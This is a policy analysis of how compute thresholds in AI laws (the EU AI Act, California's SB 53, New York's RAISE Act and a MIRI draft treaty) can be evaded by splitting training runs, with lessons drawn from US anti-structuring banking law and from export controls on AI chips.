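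Under SB 53, a developer estimates its own training compute and doesn't have to report it. The law requires a transparency report for each new frontier model that covers items such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that puts its total at 9.5 × 10²⁵ can publish nothing, which leaves the state with no figure to check. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a developer or model is covered.

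The final version of New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original test as more than 10²⁶ operations combined with compute costs above $100 million. The final version instead adopts California's definition of covered models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

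New York differs from California in who can check compliance. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. If those powers extend to the act's definitions, the department could specify how to count synthetic data or require developers near the threshold to keep records, without new legislation.

### A run of 9 × 10²⁵ followed by 2 × 10²⁵

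Suppose a model receives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and then 2 × 10²⁵ of further training, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

| Law | One company does both stages | An unrelated company does the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered from the first stage, which is nine times the threshold | The first company keeps its duties. The second usually takes on none, because it used 22% of the original compute |
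| SB 53 | Covered because the total exceeds 10²⁶ | Probably neither company is a frontier developer |
| RAISE Act as amended | Covered, as in California | Probably the same as in California, unless the department's rules provide otherwise |

In the EU, a company that does both stages gains nothing by splitting them, because it should have notified the Commission before the first stage and its duties continue through the second. If an unrelated company does the second stage, it becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute. That threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ here, so a modifier who knows the figure and uses 2 × 10²⁵ isn't a provider. A modifier who can neither learn nor estimate the figure must use a substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same 2 × 10²⁵ is about six times that amount, so this modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. Modifiers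 therefore have good reason to obtain an estimate, and the original company can impose duties on its customers by keeping the figure secret.

In California, whether the law applies depends on the second stage. A company that planned both stages from the outset "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations, so it becomes a frontier developer when it starts the first. If it decided on the second stage only after seeing the first results, it becomes one when it makes that decision. To prove the earlier date, a regulator would need budgets, chip reservations or internal plans, which is the kind of evidence an anti-evasion clause requires, even though California's rule is written as a sum.

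If an unrelated company does the second stage in California, the model may qualify as a frontier model, since the total includes the original training run. But the first company used 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the second 2 × 10²⁵, so neither used enough alone to be a frontier developer. The state could argue that the threshold in the definition of a developer incorporates the counting rule for models, so the first company's computation counts toward the second's total. However, that definition refers to computation "the person has used", which is a serious obstacle to the argument.

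### Does Article IV of the MIRI draft add successive runs?

The MIRI draft would prohibit this example at the first stage. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. In the current text, Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and post-training as a training run that takes place after pre-training. Each later round of training therefore counts as a separate run with its own limit. Article IV has no clause that adds up the compute of successive runs, and neither does the 2025 text.

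The better reading of the draft is that successive training runs are counted separately, even if the drafters assumed that they would be added together. The draft sets a separate limit for post-training, which makes sense only if post-training is a run of its own. A lawyer could still argue that pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning form a single process, because the definition of a training run lists them together and the drafters' notes describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI".

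The lower limit for post-training partly prevents developers from evading the limits by splitting a run, as an aggregation clause would. If a developer divides a run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP into two equal stages, the second stage is illegal because it either continues pre-training and brings the run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or counts as post-training and is nine times the limit of 10²³ FLOP. To reach the same total legally, the developer would have to follow the first stage with nine post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP each.

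Inspectors would probably notice such a series. Under the current text, every run above 10²² FLOP needs a report with all the code and data, and then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. Either country's inspectors could refuse the third or fourth run even if no rule added the runs together. The version published by If Anyone Builds It was weaker because it let a run go ahead if the international agency neither responded within 30 days nor extended the period.

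Developers don't have to report training runs below 10²² FLOP or get approval for them. A hundred such runs on the same model could total nearly 10²⁴ FLOP without any of them having to be reported. With sixteen H100s, this would take about two years, as long as a single run of the same total size, so the chip limit would still slow the developer. With 1,600 H100s in a declared facility, it would take about a week. Inspectors would then have to rely on checks of what the chips were running, and the operator could argue that each run was too small to need approval.

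A cumulative rule would remove that argument, but it would need a starting date. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. If their past training counted towards the strict limit, every later adjustment would be illegal, including a student's fine-tuning on a single chip. The drafters could avoid this by adding up only the training that a model and its descendants receive after the agreement enters into force. With a cumulative limit of 10²³ FLOP for the older models, a developer who planned ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would break the rule on the second run.

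To enforce such a clause, inspectors would need to know which earlier models a model was built from. This can't be reliably determined from its weights, and different people can modify copies of the same open model in different countries. Article IV lets the technical body request saved versions of a model from monitored runs, which might help it recognise a later run that starts from one of them. It would have no saved versions from runs below 10²², where the gap is widest.

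The draft also leaves out some computation that the EU counts. Generating synthetic data doesn't optimise a model's parameters, so it isn't a training run, and simple averaging of two finished models arguably isn't one either. Inspectors can still control these techniques because runs above 10²² may use only methods on an approved list, and the draft's definition of methods includes data generation. The technical body could refuse to approve distillation from large models, or approve it on the condition that the developer report the parent model's training.

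### Revenue, affiliates and changes of hands

SB 53 also sorts developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that directly or indirectly control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control.

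This is an ordinary aggregation clause that links companies by common control. If a laboratory with $200 million in revenue and a sales company with $400 million share an ultimate parent, their combined revenue is $600 million and the laboratory counts as large. The regulator can prove this from company accounts and ownership records, which exist for other reasons. Sanctions and export controls also group companies by ownership, though with different tests. New York originally identified large developers by compute, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced this with a revenue test.

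A revenue test misses some well-funded developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products can train a frontier model without counting as large, unless an investor with high revenue controls it. A fast-growing company also does not count as large until the calendar year after its revenue passes the threshold.

SB 53 has a more serious gap for splitting, because it adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly add up their computation. A parent company could have one subsidiary do the 9 × 10²⁵ stage and another do the 2 × 10²⁵ stage. The state could argue that the parent used all 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations through its subsidiaries, and a court might well agree, but the definition is unclear. The legislature could fix this by repeating the words "together with its affiliates" in the definition of a frontier developer. This would burden few innocent companies, since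 a parent that controls both subsidiaries can find out what each has trained.

The EU's approach depends less on company structure. If one company develops a model for another, which then markets it, the second company is the provider. When a consortium markets a model that several organisations developed for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the European Commission wants to assess such cases individually. Hiring several contractors therefore doesn't divide the compute total. For modifications, the test is whether the company making them is distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A sister company could formally meet that description, and the regulator would have to prove its relationship to the provider from contracts or control over the weights.

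A model that passes between unrelated companies is harder to deal with. If the later company inherited all the earlier computation, any small business that briefly fine-tuned an open frontier model would count as a frontier developer. The one-third rule in the EU and the 3 × 10²⁵ rule in SB 1047 both avoid this by ignoring small contributions. California could do the same by counting inherited computation only for companies whose own contribution exceeds some minimum. Several companies could still each stay just below the minimum, but each would need access to the weights and a reason to pass the model on.

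After a transfer, the original developer may also lose track of what happened to its model. According to Governor Hochul's statement on signing the RAISE Act, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer that files an incident report about a model modified by an unaffiliated company may describe the limits of its own knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but the report may then contain no figure for the added training.

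### Proposals for standard accounting

A common accounting standard would reduce the room for choosing a convenient total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier made a proposal for such accounting in 2025. The annex to the Commission's guidelines already works as a rough standard, since it lists what to count and gives two methods for estimating it. The first uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

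The second method estimates the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For many large language models, the total is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text a model trains on). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This formula is an approximation for one family of models and requires figures that developers often keep secret.

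Measurement error is a strong objection to relying on either method near a threshold. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, just above the EU's threshold. At 35%, they perform 9.0 × 10²⁴, just below it. Whether the presumption of systemic risk applies therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points in utilisation, which only the developer can measure well.

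The guidelines accept an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ in the earlier example is only 10% above California's threshold, so an honest estimate with the same tolerance could put it at 8.5 × 10²⁵. Legislators could address this by requiring registration at, say, 70% of the threshold, which would give the regulator the records of every developer near it. More developers would have to register, but registration is much less of a burden than the full duties.

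Number formats are easier to standardise. The EU counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, while California counts both integer and floating-point operations. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the total number of operations and the equivalent number in a 16-bit format, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to shorter numbers.

The other objection is the burden of keeping records. A developer that counts only pre-training needs the logs of one large run. To follow the EU rule, it also needs records of discarded data, of earlier models whose weights it reused, and of every round of later training. The Commission limits this work by letting providers choose their own method. It also uses a narrower count for models without systemic risk, including only computation that directly updates the parameters. Large developers can probably meet the full standard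 with little extra work, because they have to track expensive computing capacity anyway. Compliance is harder for a small company that modifies another developer's model, because that developer has the records it needs.

A more complete count is also harder for outsiders to check. They can't see how many samples a company generated and threw away, but if they know the number of chips and the dates of a run, they can calculate the run's maximum compute. For the 10,000 H100s above, the maximum at full utilisation is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That wouldn't prove the developer had crossed the EU's threshold, but it would give the AI Office a reason to ask for the utilisation logs.

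## The enforcement record in finance

US banking law has combined a reporting threshold, an aggregation clause and an anti-evasion clause since 1987, so there is a long record of how such rules work. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must send the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above $10,000. The report identifies the person who handles the cash and anyone that person acts for. A report isn't an accusation, and most concern lawful business.

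### One bank, one business day

Under the aggregation clause, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it knows "that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash paid out separately, and all its domestic branches count as one institution. The threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026.

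Suppose a shop owner deposits $6,000 at one branch and sends an employee to another branch with $5,000 on the same day. If the bank knows that both deposits are for the shop, it must report $11,000. If the employee goes the next morning, or to a different bank, neither deposit has to be reported. The clause therefore stops only simple splitting, but the bank can apply it using only its own records for a single day.

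Under the casino version of the rule, *§ 1021.313* (as reproduced by CustomsMobile), a casino is considered to know about multiple transactions if any employee learns of them on the job, including by examining its books and logs. A rule for cloud companies could use the same wording, so that a company couldn't claim not to know something its billing staff knew.

Companies with the same owner need a separate test for when to count them together. FinCEN supplemented an earlier ruling about a person who owned three incorporated businesses. The businesses had separate accounts and tax numbers, but the owner regularly used one account to pay the others' expenses. A bank doesn't have to add such companies' transactions together just because they share an owner, but it does if there are signs that they don't operate independently. California's SB 53 uses a broader test for revenue, counting affiliates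 together whether or not they operate independently.

An anti-evasion clause, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 USC 5324), covers splitting over several days or several banks. It applies to anyone who structures transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", so deposits of $9,900 on successive days can be a crime even though they never exceed the threshold under the aggregation clause. According to FindLaw's text, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another law or is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

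### Why Congress made structuring a crime

Before 1986, it was unclear whether a customer who split a transaction had broken any law. The Treasury could have required customers to file reports too, but it required only banks to do so. One defendant used about $185,200 in cash to buy about 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, using several names, some of them false. He argued that he couldn't be guilty of concealing anything because he had no duty to report. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1983, but *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from the US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, explains that several other appeals courts didn't consider structuring a crime.

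Congress responded in October 1986 with the structuring offence, which took effect in January 1987. Its main concern was drug money. A Senate report gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 checks, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank has to file a report. The Treasury added the aggregation rule in 1987. An AI law that required only cloud companies to report large customers would have the same gap that Congress had to close, because a customer could divide its work among several companies without violating any duty of its own.

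Courts soon had to decide what a defendant had to know to be guilty of the new offence. In 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Reno casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. He bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each at different banks and used them to pay $76,000 of the debt. A jury convicted him of structuring.

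In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The penalties applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, so the majority held that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. It wasn't enough that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and tried to avoid the reports.

The majority argued that people can have harmless reasons for splitting cash. Its examples included a business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and a depositor who fears that a bank's report will attract burglars. It also cited an 1873 decision about a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, in which the Court had said that anyone could lawfully write two $10 checks instead. The dissenting judges replied that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report already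 knows that the government regulates cash, so punishing them is not unfair.

According to the Department of Justice's manual, the decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offence in September 1994. The government now has to prove that someone split transactions, knew about the bank's duty to report, and meant to avoid the report. It doesn't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from a crime. The business owner in the majority's example would now be guilty of a felony.

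The same choice of words would matter in an AI law, but perhaps less. A company that rents millions of dollars' worth of computing has lawyers who read the rules, so a prosecutor could more easily show that it knew splitting was illegal, though its purpose would still be harder to prove than its knowledge.

### Operations that "appear to be linked"

Most other countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its recommendations require a financial institution to identify an occasional customer who carries out a transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, in one operation or in several that "appear to be linked". This test depends on how the transactions look to the institution, so nobody has to prove the customer's purpose. The consequence is also mild, because the institution only has to check who the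 customer is.

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, lowers the general threshold for these checks to €10,000. It defines linked transactions as two or more transactions over a specific period with the same or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics. It also bars businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services, whether in one payment or in several that appear to be linked.

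The EU test can cover transactions made on different days, which the US aggregation rule ignores, but it leaves banks less certain about which transactions to add together. The regulation leaves detailed criteria to technical standards. An AI version could treat training jobs as linked if they started from the same model weights and sent their results to the same place. Its drafters, like the EU's, would have to specify the length of the period and how similar the jobs had to be, or each cloud company would decide for itself.

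Even the narrower US rule causes this problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 13 banks and credit unions for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Some recorded who made every cash transaction, some recorded this only from a low amount such as $500, and some only above $10,000. A bank that doesn't record who made a $6,000 deposit may be unable to add it to another deposit by the same person. But recording everyone means collecting a lot of personal information that never goes into a report.

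### Twenty-one million reports a year

US financial institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. One likely reason is that the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. Adjusted, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut it by 65% in 2023.

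The dollar lost an average of about 4% of its value a year over that half-century. Computing gets cheaper much faster, so a fixed limit on chips or operations would go out of date sooner.

Law enforcement agencies look at few of the reports. Institutions filed more than 167 million from 2014 through 2023, and agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that period. When GAO also counted access through the agencies' internal systems, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the reports in 2023. These figures measure use only roughly, because an investigator can open a report without reading it, or read its main details in search results without opening it.

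The agencies value the reports. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% responded. It estimates that 91% consider the reports important to investigations or prosecutions and that 76% think a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime. But about 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. Banks file suspicious activity reports when they suspect a crime, which can include structuring.

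Figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, also show that reports that depend on judgement start more criminal investigations than automatic ones. According to its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 11.7% of its criminal investigations in fiscal year 2025 began with a report under the act. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report, which depends on judgement, and 9.2% with a currency transaction report, which is automatic. Currency transaction reports therefore started about 1% of all its criminal investigations, although GAO puts them at about 75% of all filings. This comparison slightly understates their usefulness, because investigators mostly use them to look up people they already suspect.

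The threshold also works indirectly. Officials told GAO that criminals who split their cash to avoid a currency transaction report often behave so oddly that the bank files a suspicious activity report. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year from 2019 through 2023. But bank staff also described customers who split a deposit because they are uncomfortable giving personal information, and whom the bank must then report for suspected structuring. The threshold therefore causes some of the behaviour that banks report as suspicious.

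Aggregation also adds false positives. One large bank told GAO of reports with more than 750 parties, and some investigators complained that large reports combine unrelated transactions and make it hard to trace the money. Agencies accessed 52.4% of the reports with more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports. GAO warns that reports with many names match more searches, so the higher access rate doesn't necessarily mean they are more useful.

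The cost of reporting is disputed. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40 per report, or roughly $71 million for 2023, while several banks and credit unions told GAO that each report costs them between $10 and $81. In the House debate on the 1994 amendment, a speaker described reports on legitimate transactions as "the chaff in which the kernels of illegitimate transactions hide" (*Congressional Record*, 1994).

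### Seizures of lawfully earned money

The best evidence on the structuring offence itself comes from *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The audit covers civil forfeiture, in which the government takes property without having to convict its owner. *Ratzlaf* made convictions harder in 1994 but didn't affect civil forfeiture, which never required proof of a willful violation.

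The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 IRS investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main reason for a civil seizure. After they removed five cases that didn't belong in the sample and 23 in which they couldn't determine where the money came from, 278 remained. In 252 of these, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, owners forfeited $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 each.

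The auditors had records of 229 interviews with owners, and in 141 of them the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to keeping transactions under $10,000. Many of these people had probably committed the offence as Congress defined it, with money they had earned legally, so the 91% figure should not be read as an error rate. The IRS replied that the law doesn't require the money to come from an illegal source. TIGTA answered that the forfeiture program was supposed to disrupt criminal enterprises, and that most of these owners had no connection to any.

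The admissions are weaker evidence than they appear. Agents gave owners the standard warning about their rights in only five of the 229 interviews, and in 110 they mentioned the seizure only at the end. Some owners had an innocent explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could carry. TIGTA judged the explanations reasonable in 54 cases, and in 43 of those it found no evidence that the IRS had considered them.

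The IRS usually based its seizures on the pattern of transactions. TIGTA examined the supporting documents for 235 seizures, and 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29% also listed transactions above $10,000, which would be unusual for someone trying to avoid reports. In 37%, the bank had added up transactions from the same day and filed a report. The owners in those cases still lost their money, even though the aggregation clause had worked and the government had received the information they were supposedly hiding.

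Courts had little chance to correct such decisions. Only one of the 252 owners with lawfully earned money took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. The agencies also had a financial interest in forfeitures. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from 2012 through 2015, 44% went to other agencies that took part in the investigations, mostly state and local ones. TIGTA doesn't claim that this money influenced which cases the agencies chose.

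### The 2019 restriction

In October 2014, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. Congress wrote a similar restriction into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source, or if the owner structured it to conceal a crime other than structuring. The owner can also demand a prompt court hearing.

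The act limits only seizures, and only those by the IRS. Structuring lawfully earned money is still a crime, so Congress kept a broad prohibition but narrowed the harshest remedy. An AI law could do the same. A developer that divided an ordinary training run to avoid paperwork might have to register the run and pay a modest fine, while a court could order it to forfeit its chips only if it had also concealed a prohibited run. Mistakes would then do less harm, which matters when a regulator's only evidence is a pattern of rentals.

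### Undetected structuring

None of these figures shows how much structuring goes undetected. Suspicious activity reports cover only what bank staff and software notice, and TIGTA's sample contains only people whose property the government had already seized. If reports of suspected structuring fall from one year to the next, customers may be splitting transactions less often or hiding it better.

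Convictions are no better as a measure of structuring. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, lists four structuring convictions for fiscal year 2026, but the count may cover only part of the year or only cases where structuring was the main charge. To estimate how much structuring goes undetected, researchers would need to examine a random sample of accounts that no bank had reported. Even then, someone who deposits $3,000 at each of several banks would look like an ordinary small business.

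The record therefore can't show that anti-structuring rules stop most evasion. It does show that a bank can detect a same-day split at its own branches, and that a purpose rule enforced by looking for patterns of transactions can mostly affect people it wasn't meant to catch.

### Cash, chips and cloud accounts

Banking has four features that help regulators find structuring. Banks are licensed intermediaries, they identify their customers, they keep durable records, and they count everything in a common unit. Chip sales and cloud rental have these features only in part.

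| | Cash at a bank | AI chip sales | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed intermediary | Yes | No general licence for sales within the US | No general licence |
| Identified customer | Yes, usually with a tax number | The first buyer, who may resell | The account holder, with checks that vary by company |
| Durable records | Account records and government reports | Invoices and serial numbers, but often no record of resale | Bills, with technical logs only as long as the company keeps them |
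| Common unit | Dollars | TPP or H100-equivalents | Chip-hours, which give only a maximum for FLOP |

The lack of a licence isn't a serious obstacle for chip sales, because US law already requires ordinary sellers of goods to report large cash payments. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who receives more than $10,000 in cash in the course of business to report it, whether it arrives in one transaction or in "2 or more related transactions". A similar rule could require distributors to report any customer who bought more than 16 H100-equivalents through one or more related sales. Distributors have the invoices to do this, but each would see only its own sales, and not what happened to the chips after a resale.

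In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that companies renting out cloud computing check their customers as banks do. The US government would set a threshold of computing high enough to spare most users and adjust it over time. Providers would verify the identities of their large customers, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argue that this allows more precise control than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or cut off access at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after shipping the chip.

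These checks would give cloud rental the identified customers and durable records it now has only in part. The US rule of November 2026 also contains diligence duties. Computation would still be measured less exactly than cash, because a bank knows how much cash it has received, while rental records show only the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. Counting rented chip-hours would avoid this uncertainty, but it would include hours when the chips were idle.

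### When each provider has only part of the record

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ at each of four cloud companies, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. If the law used the banks' aggregation rule, no company would file a report, because each would know only about its own share. Ratzlaf used the same method when he bought one check from each bank. A structuring offence would cover a developer that meant to avoid the threshold, but somebody would first have to notice that the four rentals were connected.

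Banking law has three ways to combine separate records. Banks send their reports to a single database, which investigators can search by name or tax number. Banks must also report suspicious transactions below the threshold. Under the 314(a) program, law enforcement agencies can ask financial institutions across the country, through FinCEN, about a suspect's accounts and transactions. GAO estimates that 66% of agencies could have used this program in place of currency transaction reports, though mostly less efficiently. Customer checks at each cloud company wouldn't provide any of these by themselves.

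A lower threshold for reports to a central register would help most. If every cloud company reported customers that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, all four companies in the example would report, and the regulator could add up the shares. The developer would need more than ten companies to keep each share below 10²⁵ and still reach 10²⁶. Few customers can afford a run of 10²⁵, so the register would receive far fewer reports than the 20.9 million that FinCEN receives, and a small staff could read each one and telephone the customer.

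This depends on the four companies recording the same customer. A developer that rented through four subsidiaries would appear in the register under four names. Tracing those names to one owner became harder in March 2025, when FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting their owners, as GAO describes. The register would also need reports from foreign cloud companies, or the developer could rent some of its computing power abroad without being recorded.

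Chips on a developer's own premises are a larger gap. Someone who keeps cash at home avoids the bank's report but has trouble making a large purchase with it, so most large sums eventually pass through an institution that must report them. But a developer can train a model on its own chips without any intermediary, so the last outside record may be the invoice for the hardware.

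## The record of export limits on chips, orders and yearly quantities

US export rules on AI chips have limited the value of an order, the performance of a chip and the quantity a buyer can receive in a year. Companies can get around the first limit by dividing the order, the second by redesigning the chip and the third by adding buyers.

### Small orders and a yearly total

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has long let exporters ship certain controlled goods without a license if the order is small enough. This exception, in section 740.3 of its regulations, has a separate dollar limit for each category of goods. The law firm Tucker Arensberg gives the example of a category of computer equipment limited to $5,000 per order.

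As amended in 2008, the section forbids exporters to split an order to get below the limit. An exporter can't present a $9,000 order as two orders of $4,500, or send it in two shipments, to make it appear to meet the limit. Exporters and buyers also may not "structure or adjust orders" to meet the limit. Read literally, this covers a buyer who trims an order from $5,200 to $5,000 to avoid applying for a license, even though the order was never split. An order already within the limit may be sent in several shipments.

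The section also has an aggregation clause, which applies whatever the buyer's purpose. In a calendar year, the same consignee (the recipient of the goods) can receive at most twelve times the order limit in each category without a license. With a limit of $5,000, that is $60,000 a year. After twelve genuine orders of $5,000, a thirteenth needs a license. A buyer who divides one $60,000 purchase into twelve orders stays within the yearly total but breaks the ban on splitting. If nobody detects the split, the yearly total still limits what the buyer gains from it.

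The yearly total covers shipments that reach the same buyer through different intermediaries. But section 740.3 doesn't treat companies with the same owner as one consignee, and it doesn't require buyers to tell an exporter what they have bought from others. An exporter can therefore check the total only against its own invoices. A dollar limit is also a poor measure of computing power, since $5,000 buys more of it every year.

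### Chips designed to stay below the 2022 limit

In October 2022, BIS began to require a license for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The control applied to a chip only if it reached both of these thresholds:

bit length × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4,800

interconnect speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The first is essentially what BIS now calls TPP. The second is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters when many of them train one model. Nvidia's A100 had a score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of 600, so the control only just covered it.

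A chip needed an export license only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia had to keep its chips below only one of them. For the Chinese market, it sold the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It then reduced the H100's interconnect speed to make the H800, which it could sell in China without a license even though the chip's computing performance was more than three times the first threshold.

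According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency later learned that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

In October 2023, BIS removed the interconnect test and added a measure called performance density:

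performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes all the chip's logic dies made with a modern, non-planar process. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a chip is in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

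BIS added the density test partly to stop buyers from getting around the control by buying a larger number of smaller data-center chips that together would be as powerful. The test works because dividing a chip doesn't change its density. Suppose a designer cuts an H100, which has a TPP of 15,824 and a die of 814 square millimeters, into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, so a limit on TPP alone wouldn't cover any of them. But each also has a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.4 and the control still applies.

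Because of the density test, the designer would have to split the H100 into ten parts instead of four to escape the limits. Each part would then have a TPP of 1,582, just below the floor of 1,600. Ten chips need more packaging, boards and connections than four, and they lose more time exchanging data.

A designer could instead lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon. Matching an H100 with chips below a density of 5.92 would take more than 2,670 square millimeters of silicon, over three times the area of an H100's die. This would be expensive, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough might pay for it.

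BIS also created a second category for somewhat weaker chips. It covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the TPP minimum in the first definition and the density minimum in the second.

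| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

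It takes almost seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, but each H20 has more memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80). A buyer limited by memory rather than speed therefore lost much less than you would expect from the TPP figures. In April 2025, the US government sent Nvidia a letter saying that it needed a license for the H20 as well, but did not change the published thresholds.

The 2023 thresholds are easier to apply than most aggregation clauses because they cover one chip at a time. A regulator needs only the chip's specifications and doesn't have to find out who owns it or what it is connected to. But the thresholds don't stop a buyer from collecting many chips that are each below them. The control on complete computers has the same limitation. It applies only if a chip inside the computer exceeds the thresholds, so a server full of H20s would not be covered, however high its total TPP.

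The density test could have affected many ordinary graphics cards, whose chips are small but dense. BIS therefore exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers, unless their TPP is at least 4,800. As a result, a chip's classification depends partly on how its manufacturer markets it.

### Transistors in the whole package

A designer can also divide a chip during manufacturing. Many designers order dies from a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and hire a second company to package them. One package can hold several dies, so the foundry may not know how powerful the finished product will be.

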